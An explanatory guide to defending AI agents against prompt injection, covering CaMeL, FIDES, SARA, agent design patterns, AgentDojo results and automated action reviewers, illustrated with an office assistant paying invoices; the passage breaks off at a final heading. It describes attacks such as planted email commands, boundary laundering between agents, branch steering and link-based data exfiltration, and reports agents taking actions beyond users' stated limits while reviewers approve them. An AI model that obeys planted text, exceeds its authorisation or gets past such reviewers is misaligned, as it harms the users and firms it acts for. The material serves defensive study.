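Willison called the 2023 design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and unpleasant to use, and because one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. He had missed another flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its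 plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL's program and labels

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, described that flaw and a remedy in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), keeps the two models and tracks where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a short program that finds an address in an email and sends a reminder there. For Ruth's request to pay this week's invoices and note the delivery dates, the privileged model might write something like this:

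```
for email in search_mail("invoices, past seven days"):
    invoice = extract(email, [supplier, amount, account, delivery])
    pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
    add_to_calendar(invoice.supplier, invoice.delivery)
```

The privileged model writes the program before anything has opened the mailbox. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line, does the rest:

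1. It fetches the emails and gives each one a label that records its source and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities.
2. At the "extract" line, it passes an email to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set form with four fields.
3. It copies the label onto everything derived from the email, so the account number still counts as coming from an outsider however many steps later the program uses it.
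4. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that somebody wrote in advance. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and it allows or refuses the call.

In Willison's example, the policy always allows fetching an email but allows sending one only to a trusted address. Because extracting values is easier than planning, the quarantined model can be a small one that runs on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the larger model then never sees the mail.

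### The invoice task with a planted command

One of this week's emails looks like an invoice but also contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to forward the firm's contracts to a stranger. The program has no line that sends mail, and nothing in the email can add one. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it can only put wrong values in the four fields it fills in.

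A command to pay the stranger's account gets further. The quarantined model puts the stranger's number in the account field, and the program passes it to the line of code that makes the payment. Willison's 2023 design would make the payment. CaMeL's interpreter labels the number as coming from an email, so a policy that accepts only account numbers from the firm's own records stops the payment.

### The same task with false data

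Suppose a thief copies a real supplier's invoice and changes the bank account number, but adds no instructions for a model to follow. The quarantined model reads the number correctly, and the program pays the invoice because Ruth asked it to pay invoices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that sorts files for an accounts department. In the safest of their designs, the most a malicious file can do is get classed as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by planting an actual invoice.

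The labels do not distinguish the thief's number from the supplier's, because both arrived by email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample rule that blocks any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. That rule would block payment of the forged invoice, but also of every genuine one. If Ruth relaxes the rule so that her suppliers get paid, it can also allow a payment to the thief.

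The payment is safer if the program takes only the supplier's name from the email and looks up the account number in records that the assistant cannot edit. A payment prompted by a forged invoice then goes to the real supplier. The forged invoice still determines the amount unless the program checks it against an order. If the thief gets his own account number into the firm's records, it carries a trusted label and passes every check, because the label records only where the number came from and the interpreter cannot tell whether it is correct.

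### The guarantee and its assumptions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines two protections that CaMeL provides. The first is control-flow integrity. An agent's control flow is which tools it calls and in what order, and it has integrity if the agent never leaves a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add a branch. The second protection is that the interpreter enforces the chosen policies on every tool call. With no policies, CaMeL provides only control-flow integrity.

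This guarantee holds however thoroughly an attacker fools the quarantined model, and unlike a measured attack success rate, it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it depends on several assumptions, and Ruth's office could easily break some of them.

The user's request must be trustworthy, because the privileged model treats pasted text as the user's own words. Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a phishing message can persuade someone to type or paste a harmful request.

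Tool descriptions must be trustworthy too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) states this assumption for a related Microsoft system. The assumption fails if an outside supplier can rewrite a tool's description, as Invariant Labs showed with WhatsApp. The same problem arises if the privileged model reads the assistant's memory while planning.

The interpreter must also track every dependency. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, models such agents in a small formal language in which an address taken from an email stays labelled as untrusted. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the paper found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences. Suppose a program sets "hold payment" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the email mentions a dispute. If the email doesn't mention one, the value stays "no" because of that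 omission, but it may still be labelled as coming from the program.

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property, non-interference. Roughly, changing the untrusted input must not change the agent's visible behaviour, apart from whether it finishes. Without a deliberate exception, an assistant that met this standard could not pay an amount it had read in an invoice.

The guarantee also does not cover some leaks. Tallam and Miller note that an outsider could learn a secret from how many times a program repeats a harmless request, or how long it takes. They also warn that a summary can repeat a planted sentence to the user, who may then act on it. The policies cannot prevent this because they check tool calls, and none takes place.

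### Several protected agents can still fail together

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it does not hold when agents give each other work. They built a three-agent system, with each agent running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, had the quarantined model summarise them, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

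Neither of the first two agents changed its plan. But the coordinator put the summary in its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as its user's request. The model then wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of such agents with at least one untrusted source lacks control-flow integrity as a whole.

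One proposed remedy is to split every message between agents into an instruction, which may not depend on anything a tool returned, and a separate bundle of values, which is never passed to the receiving agent's privileged model. If Ruth's mail assistant hands work to a payment assistant, she should ask her supplier whether the messages between them separate instructions from values in this way.

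### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these designs, gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. It
 plants instructions with 35 attack goals in the output of the agent's tools. CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark, and Tallam and Miller put its task completion rate at 67%. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) reports a retest with two small models on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. The table lists the figure for the unprotected agent first, then the figure with CaMeL.

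| Model and benchmark | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 72.5%, 40.9% | 56.0%, 46.3% | 15.8%, 0.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 87.7%, 71.7% | 57.4%, 77.9% | 33.3%, 0.28% |
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDyn | 65.0%, 25.3% | 54.6%, 31.2% | 16.1%, 0.12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 79.0%, 49.4% | 58.8%, 53.3% | 30.9%, 0.21% |

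With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from about 557 to 4 out of 3,528. Protected agents generally completed far fewer tasks, but with Gemini on AgentDojo the protected agent completed more tasks under attack than the unprotected one, which the attacks often diverted. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. The retest does not support that for small models, although the researchers who ran it were proposing a rival defence.

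CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, and running each agent under CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also split AgentDojo's tools among cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. With CaMeL on each agent, attack success fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, and every attack that still worked involved boundary laundering. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%, so AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to show how much CaMeL adds to such models. They warn that GPT-5.5's result does not show that it is immune to attackers who adapt.

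### What each design pattern gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the fixed plan, the two-model design and CaMeL's program.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody put on the list, and any reasoning about results | Nothing, if it sits in the results |
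| Plan, then execute | The harness runs only the calls listed before reading | Changing course after reading | Alter the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Work that needs several documents read together | Get its own document misjudged |
| Two models | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | The planner's view of the text | Alter what the reading model returns |
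| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading | Any step that the program doesn't anticipate | Alter values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | The details of how the user put the request | Distort the step before the removal |

The last pattern is mainly for services with hostile users, such as a customer trying to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount. Map-reduce suits part of Ruth's work well, because whether an email contains an invoice is a yes-or-no question.

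It is less clear how narrow an answer has to be. For an agent that writes software, the paper suggests letting outside documentation through only as a strictly formatted description, with names of up to 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wonders whether an inventive attacker could fit something harmful into a name that short.

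Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' text should rarely decide which actions it takes. But they still see a danger in replies. If Ruth uses the assistant to answer an attacker's email, text hidden in the email could make it look up extra confidential material and conceal it in the answer.

### When the plan has to depend on what the agent reads

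Costa and colleagues give a formal test for whether a fixed plan can work at all. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the stored data is d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. Moving Thursday's staff meeting to Friday passes the test. Completing the tasks due today in a to-do list does not, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do.

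A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo, and about half of each program was fallbacks that never ran. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before every step.

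A program with more branches also gives an attacker more branches to choose from. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks in which false information on the screen makes a program take a branch that its planner wrote for another situation. If Ruth's program pays invoices marked "urgent" the same day, a thief can get same-day payment by writing "urgent" on an invoice.

A program with too few branches can make mistakes even without an attacker. In the maintenance tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran, an agent sometimes could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program that had called the agent continued. Ruth's program would likewise pay an invoice even if the sender had written the next day to withdraw it, unless the privileged model had included a branch for that case.

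Microsoft's FIDES system lets the agent plan one step at a time and uses labels to decide what it may still do. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether outsiders could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may see it. When data is combined, the result counts as open to outside influence if any of its sources was, and only people who may see every source may see it. If Ruth and the accountant may read one letter, and Ruth and her partner another, only Ruth may read a summary of both.

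The labels also apply to the context window. Once a stranger's email enters it, the whole window counts as untrusted, and the policy can refuse any payment the model then requests. To keep one email from blocking the agent's later actions, FIDES stores such text in named variables, as Willison proposed, and opens them only when necessary. A model without tools can inspect a variable and return an answer of a fixed type.

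With suitable policies enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, or 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES.

### Separating a proposed action from its authorisation

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* takes a looser approach with a system called SARA, which lets the agent read everything and propose any action. Outside text can supply details for an action the user has already authorised, but it can't authorise a new one.

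SARA first turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, operations and recipients. Each time a tool returns something, a separate model examines it without seeing the user's goal and records any requested actions, along with details such as addresses. Once it has recorded such an action, every proposed tool call with an outside effect must fit the contract, follow from earlier authorised steps, and have a legitimate source for each argument. An address that first appeared in one of these requests does not become legitimate just because it appears again in a later search.

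On the four combinations of model and benchmark in the earlier table, attacks succeeded against SARA 0.06% to 0.63% of the time. Without attacks, SARA lowered the task completion rate by 6 to 12 percentage points, while CaMeL lowered it by 16 to 40. When the researchers switched off the record of urged actions, attack success with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 3.37%. Both defences roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed in that test.

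SARA has no formal guarantee, because it relies on models for its main judgements and they can be wrong. It also doesn't aim to stop data that contains no instructions from affecting the agent's actions. If an email contains an instruction to pay a new account, SARA records the instruction and should refuse the payment. But if that account's number appears on the invoice only as the supplier's bank details, it seems to be a fact that SARA lets an agent use.

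### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's designers say that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because users have to write the security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that relies on ordinary users to do this. Tallam and Miller expect problems in large organisations too, because hundreds of tools would each need their own policy function and the rules would become inconsistent over time.

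In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fourteen let users write some kind of rule, but none let them label data by how much they trust it. Many products accept rules in plain language, which have the same weakness as any restriction written into a prompt. Having a model write stricter rules is not yet reliable either. One rule generator the paper cites missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints.

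Software can check a plan against the rules before any of it runs. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts CaMeL's program into a map of every path it could take and uses a standard verification tool to search for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to rewrite the program. An invoice run with a forbidden payment would then fail before the first payment instead of halfway through. Because the map simplifies loops, the check sometimes rejects a safe program. It also can't detect a harmful action that no written rule forbids.

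Ruth should not have to program any of this. She can tell the assistant's supplier that account numbers must come from the firm's records, that amounts must match an order, and that mail may go only to addresses on the client list. The supplier can turn each of these rules into a policy. Ruth can test the account-number rule with two dummy invoices, one with a regular supplier's real account number and one with a digit of that number changed. The first invoice should go through, and the assistant should never request a payment to the altered number.

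## Reviewing actions before they take effect

Rules like these can stop a payment to the wrong account, but they don't determine whether the assistant should apologise to a client, cancel a meeting, or pay a genuine invoice for twice the usual amount. Its permissions allow all three, and whether each is right depends on what Ruth wanted. Either she or an automated reviewer has to judge these actions before the harness carries them out. An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions.

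### Sorting the actions

Under the confirmation policy OpenAI set in early 2025, its browsing agent Operator had to ask the user before making payments, sending emails or deleting calendar events, and it could not buy or sell shares at all. A system that also has an automated reviewer can let an action run freely, send it to the reviewer, send it to the user, or forbid it.

Ruth can choose between them by asking whether she could undo the action, how much it could cost, who else it would affect, and how clearly she asked for it. How clearly she asked can change how the assistant should treat the same action. The assistant can cancel her two o'clock meeting with the accountant if she tells it to, but if she only tells it to clear her afternoon, it should check with her before cancelling on anyone outside the firm.

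| Action | What matters most | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox or draft a reply | Nothing leaves the firm | Runs freely |
| Add a private calendar entry | Ruth can delete it | Runs freely |
| Move a meeting with a client | The client sees the change | Automated reviewer |
| Answer a supplier's question about a delivery | Ruth can't recall it, but little is at stake | Automated reviewer |
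| Pay invoices that match orders | Up to £5,000 each, to known suppliers | Ruth, once for the whole list |
| Send a contract outside the firm | Ruth can't recall it, and it may expose a client | Ruth, every time |
| Add a payee or change an account number | It could redirect every later payment | Forbidden |
| Change its own permissions or logs | It could disable the other checks | Forbidden |

Most of what agents do falls in the upper rows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and almost half were for software work, where old versions are easy to restore. Ruth's share of irreversible actions would be higher, since Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer.

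### What an approval prompt has to show

Ruth can't judge a payment from a prompt that contains only a request to allow it. The prompt should show the supplier's name, the account number, the amount and the matching order, and whether the account matches the one in the firm's records. For a message, it should list every recipient and attachment and show any private information that would leave the firm. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar check in ChatGPT. When the assistant is about to send an outside party something it learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer.

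The harness should build the approval prompt from the tool call itself. A misled model might describe a payment to a thief as a routine settlement, but the call would still contain the thief's account number. The approval should apply only to the exact call Ruth saw, since a supplier can change a tool's description after she has approved the tool.

Review also requires the user to be present. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's agent has a "Watch Mode" on sensitive websites that pauses the agent if the user switches to another browser tab. However, the software cannot detect whether a user who keeps the tab open is paying attention.

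### Why people approve without reading

Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined prompted users for approval while the agent worked. They argue that agent security is mainly a problem of how people and agents interact. Approval offers strong protection in principle, but it requires more of the user's attention than the other common safeguards, and a single programming request can produce dozens of prompts.

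Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they do object when asked about the whole job.

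Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study, but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

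The testers added little to the automated reviewer. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. The testers did even worse on the commands the reviewer missed than on the rest.

This comparison probably understates how well people review actions in their own offices. The testers had none of their own data at stake, and Ruth would check a payment from her firm's account more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to Ruth, because that finding compares testers with other testers.

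Too many permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the software to stop asking about system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that starts a Python program, a rule that lets an agent do almost anything.

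Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance, partly because they seem to switch to watching the agent as it works. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Watching works for a programming job that goes wrong over several minutes, but a payment goes through before anyone can interrupt it.

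Ruth should therefore approve payments as a list. At the end of an invoice run, the assistant could show her seven payments with their total and mark the one that is higher than usual. She would answer one question a week instead of seven, and she could compare the payments with one another.

Wang and colleagues recommend requiring more approval for riskier actions. They cite a research system that did this and stopped every targeted attack in its tests, while losing 2% of its usefulness. Their April 2026 survey concluded that no product relied solely on a language model to decide whether an action was safe. That August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

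### Auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode screens what the agent reads and checks what it is about to do. The two checks fit into the agent's cycle as follows.

1. A tool returns a web page, file or message. Before the text enters the context window, a detector looks for attempts to take over the agent. If it finds one, the harness adds a warning to the text.
2. The agent requests an action. Reading, searching and editing files within the project go ahead without review, since the project's version history makes edits easy to inspect.
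3. For anything else, a reviewing model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness turns to the user, or ends the job if no user is present.

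The warning in step 1 is the weaker layer. OpenAI argues that such filters usually miss a fully developed injection, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. Its example is an email attack, reported in 2025, that looked like a routine follow-up about a staffing project and worked half the time in testing.

A reviewer can miss a dangerous action or raise a false alarm about a harmless one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Anthropic's quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. With the second look, false alarms fell to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. But misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions where the agent went further than an employee wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true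 miss rate for such actions could be from about 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request did not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. Likewise, if Ruth asks her assistant to sort out a client's complaint, she hasn't agreed to a refund.

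Auto mode also reviews work that one agent passes to another. A helper agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so the reviewer checks them when the first agent sends them. The reviewer then checks everything the helper did before the result goes back to the first agent. These checks cover the gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents running CaMeL, but they don't guarantee protection.

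Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real programming work. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo had kept some attacks secret for the second round, so it is less likely that the reviewer improved only because it had learned the first set.

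Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret because users chose their own approval mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users who approved each step may have been doing riskier work.

### Auto-review

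OpenAI's Codex programming agent acts freely inside a sandbox. When it asks to do something outside, a feature called Auto-review has a second model review the request. The product's documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that this replaces a human reviewer with a model and leaves the sandbox and its limits unchanged.

Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected 7. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the agent would have interrupted people 720 times.

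| Reviewer | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real actions that went too far | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | Artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Real tool calls | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Auto-review | Artificial actions that went too far | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | Blocked 0.9% |

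These figures don't show which product is better, because each company wrote its own tests. The 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack, and it rose to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional cases were not serious enough to block. The 0.9% counts a block as wrong if the user approved the action, but users approve so much without reading that some of those blocks may have been right. Cursor, which makes another programming agent, reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. But a product that sends only its riskiest actions to review should block a larger share of them.

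Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can fail. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and it does not review what the agent does inside the sandbox. It is therefore a poor substitute for keeping client files out of the sandbox.

### The tests of Dots

OpenAI adapted Auto-review for Dots by adding instructions suited to their work, and tested the result on altered records of its own employees' agents. GPT-6 Astra edited each record so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the part of a message in which the user had permitted it. OpenAI made 30 such cases in each of six categories:

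- disclosing private data
- destroying or damaging something
- spending money or entering an agreement
- misusing credentials or weakening security
- sending or publishing something without permission
- acting when it was ambiguous whether the user had agreed.

OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unaltered requests to see how often the reviewer rejected ordinary work. It found that the reviewer did well overall but somewhat worse when authorisation was ambiguous. The altered cases were deliberately difficult and often borderline, so OpenAI did not expect a perfect score. Thirty cases per category is also a small sample, so a reviewer that caught all 30 could still miss almost one in ten similar actions, at 95% confidence.

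OpenAI revised its confirmation policy after human testing of Dots, and the revised policy remained effective even in retests where the user had told the agent never to ask permission and to work entirely alone. The policy also limits contact with agents outside the user's group unless the user explicitly asks for it. The policy's instructions rank higher in the harness for Dots than they do in Codex. This helps when a user's impatient message conflicts with the policy, but the protection still depends on the model following the policy.

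### When nobody has stated the limits

An independent test in November 2026 produced far worse results than the companies' own tests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three programming agents 128 maintenance tasks with vague instructions and no attacker. The reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the task's limits. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three reviewers distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones.

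The reviewers could hardly have done much better with the information they had, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of job tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. A careful colleague wouldn't have known about the limit either, but might have asked whose files to delete.

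Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, and put the same actions to the reviewers again.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when a company only makes a reviewer stricter. The "before" figure for Claude Code differs from the earlier 54% because its reviewer doesn't always give the same answer. On the same 24 forbidden actions, the reviewer made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three rounds.

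Some errors remained even when the reviewer correctly identified the limits. In one round, Codex's reviewer rated 76 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, mostly reasoning that the harm would be limited. A confirmation policy should state that low risk does not make up for a lack of permission.

The agents also improved when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated. None proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. The sentences stating the limits came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, but Ruth's won't always be. She could still improve greatly on "pay this week's invoices" by telling the assistant to pay each invoice once if it comes from a supplier on the firm's list and matches an open order, and to leave anything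 else for her.

### Whether one model can check another

Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another is circular, because text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer.

Giving the reviewer different information partly answers the objection. Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Suppose a planted email causes Ruth's assistant to try to forward a contract. The reviewer would receive her request to pay invoices and the proposed message with the contract attached, but not the planted email. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool results, the reviewer did worse on actions that had gone too far.

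The reviewer can also lack facts it needs. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a command to cancel a computing job often contained only the job's number, while the job owner's name appeared in an earlier search result. Even with the limits stated, reviewers approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they couldn't see tool results, compared with 4% when they could. Codex's reviewer sees shortened tool results, so it has more facts but is also exposed to more untrusted text. In an office, the harness could look up a few facts and pass them to the reviewer in fixed fields, such as whether an account number matches the firm's records.

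Giving the reviewing model different information from the acting model doesn't help when both depend on the same false fact or unclear request. If a forged invoice matches a real order, the payment will look right to a reviewer that never saw the invoice.

It also helps to ask the reviewing model narrower questions. A model asked whether Ruth named the recipient of a payment is much harder to persuade than one asked whether the payment is appropriate, which has to weigh everything it has been told. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training examples, so a reviewer that does well on payments may do badly on contracts. If a question is narrow enough, ordinary software can answer it, which avoids the circularity of using one model to check another.

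Using a stronger model as the reviewer is less dependable. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and what the user wanted, but a stronger model still can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given. In the tests with unstated limits, one approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions in Codex, while the usual reviewer approved 77.

Adding a second reviewer can prevent mistaken approvals but also block legitimate requests. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested models on 1,215 requests for access, 767 of them legitimate. The best model reviewing alone wrongly approved one request. Requiring a second model to agree removed that mistake but blocked 171 legitimate requests.

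Jing and colleagues also found that a malfunctioning reviewer can look strict. In one test, a reviewer stopped all 80 forbidden actions, but it had correctly rejected only 22. The software blocked the other 58 by default because it couldn't read the reviewer's answers. The same reviewer let through only 10 of 80 permitted actions. When the researchers forced its answers into a readable form, it still stopped all 80 forbidden actions and let through 71 permitted ones. Ruth should therefore ask her supplier how many legitimate actions the reviewer lets through, as well as how many dangerous ones it stops.

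### Checking links that could carry data out

OpenAI checks outgoing links with a test that software can perform, rather than relying on a broad judgement. The check is meant to prevent leaks like EchoLeak, in which a web address carried private data out. A list of trusted sites isn't enough, because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check made before an agent opens a web address. A separate program explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. This program has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent opens an address, the software looks for that exact address in the record. If it is there, the agent can open it without asking the user, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. If it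 isn't there, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation.

The check does not depend on whether the agent has been misled, so persuading the model does not help an attacker pass it. But it covers only data in the address itself, and a public page can still contain false information or planted instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's assessment, concludes that attacks have become more complex but that the problem isn't solved. Ruth will probably also get warnings about harmless private links, such as a parcel-tracking page or a shared document, because these are unlikely to appear in a public record. OpenAI notes that frequent warnings can train people to click through them.

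### How many alarms are false

If attacks are rare, most of a reviewer's alarms will be false, even if its false-alarm rate is very low. Suppose a company's assistants take 1,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. In ten days, they take one hostile action and 9,999 others.

At auto mode's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer blocks about 40 of the harmless actions. If it misses 5.7% of hostile ones, as in the test on artificial data theft, it catches 0.94 of an attack on average. That makes about 42 false alarms for each true one. In general, with a false-alarm rate f, a miss rate m and a hostile share h, the number of false alarms for each true one is

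f(1 − h) / (h(1 − m))

The number of false alarms per true alarm depends far more on the share of hostile actions than on the miss rate. A miss rate of 17% would give 48 false alarms for each true one. But if one action in 100 were hostile, the ratio would be about 0.4, and if one in a million were, it would be about 4,200. At the original hostile share, the quick first check in auto mode, with its 8.5% false-alarm rate, would produce about 870 false alarms for each true one, so the second check is worth having despite the extra misses.

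Over a year, the company would have about 1,460 false alarms, catch 34 attacks and miss two. A person who had to review every alarm would see four a day, nearly all of them false, and would soon approve them as automatically as the testers did. Auto mode avoids this by returning the first blocks to the agent. After a false alarm, the agent then usually just has to try again, and a person hears only about repeated blocks.

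The company could also send fewer harmless actions, such as searches or drafts, to review, but most false alarms probably come from other actions. The calculation also assumes that attacks resemble those in the test and that the reviewer raises false alarms as often in an office as it did for Anthropic's programmers. Ruth's supplier could measure the office's false-alarm rate by running the reviewer for a month without letting it block anything and counting the actions it would have blocked.

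### Delay, undo, logs and stopping

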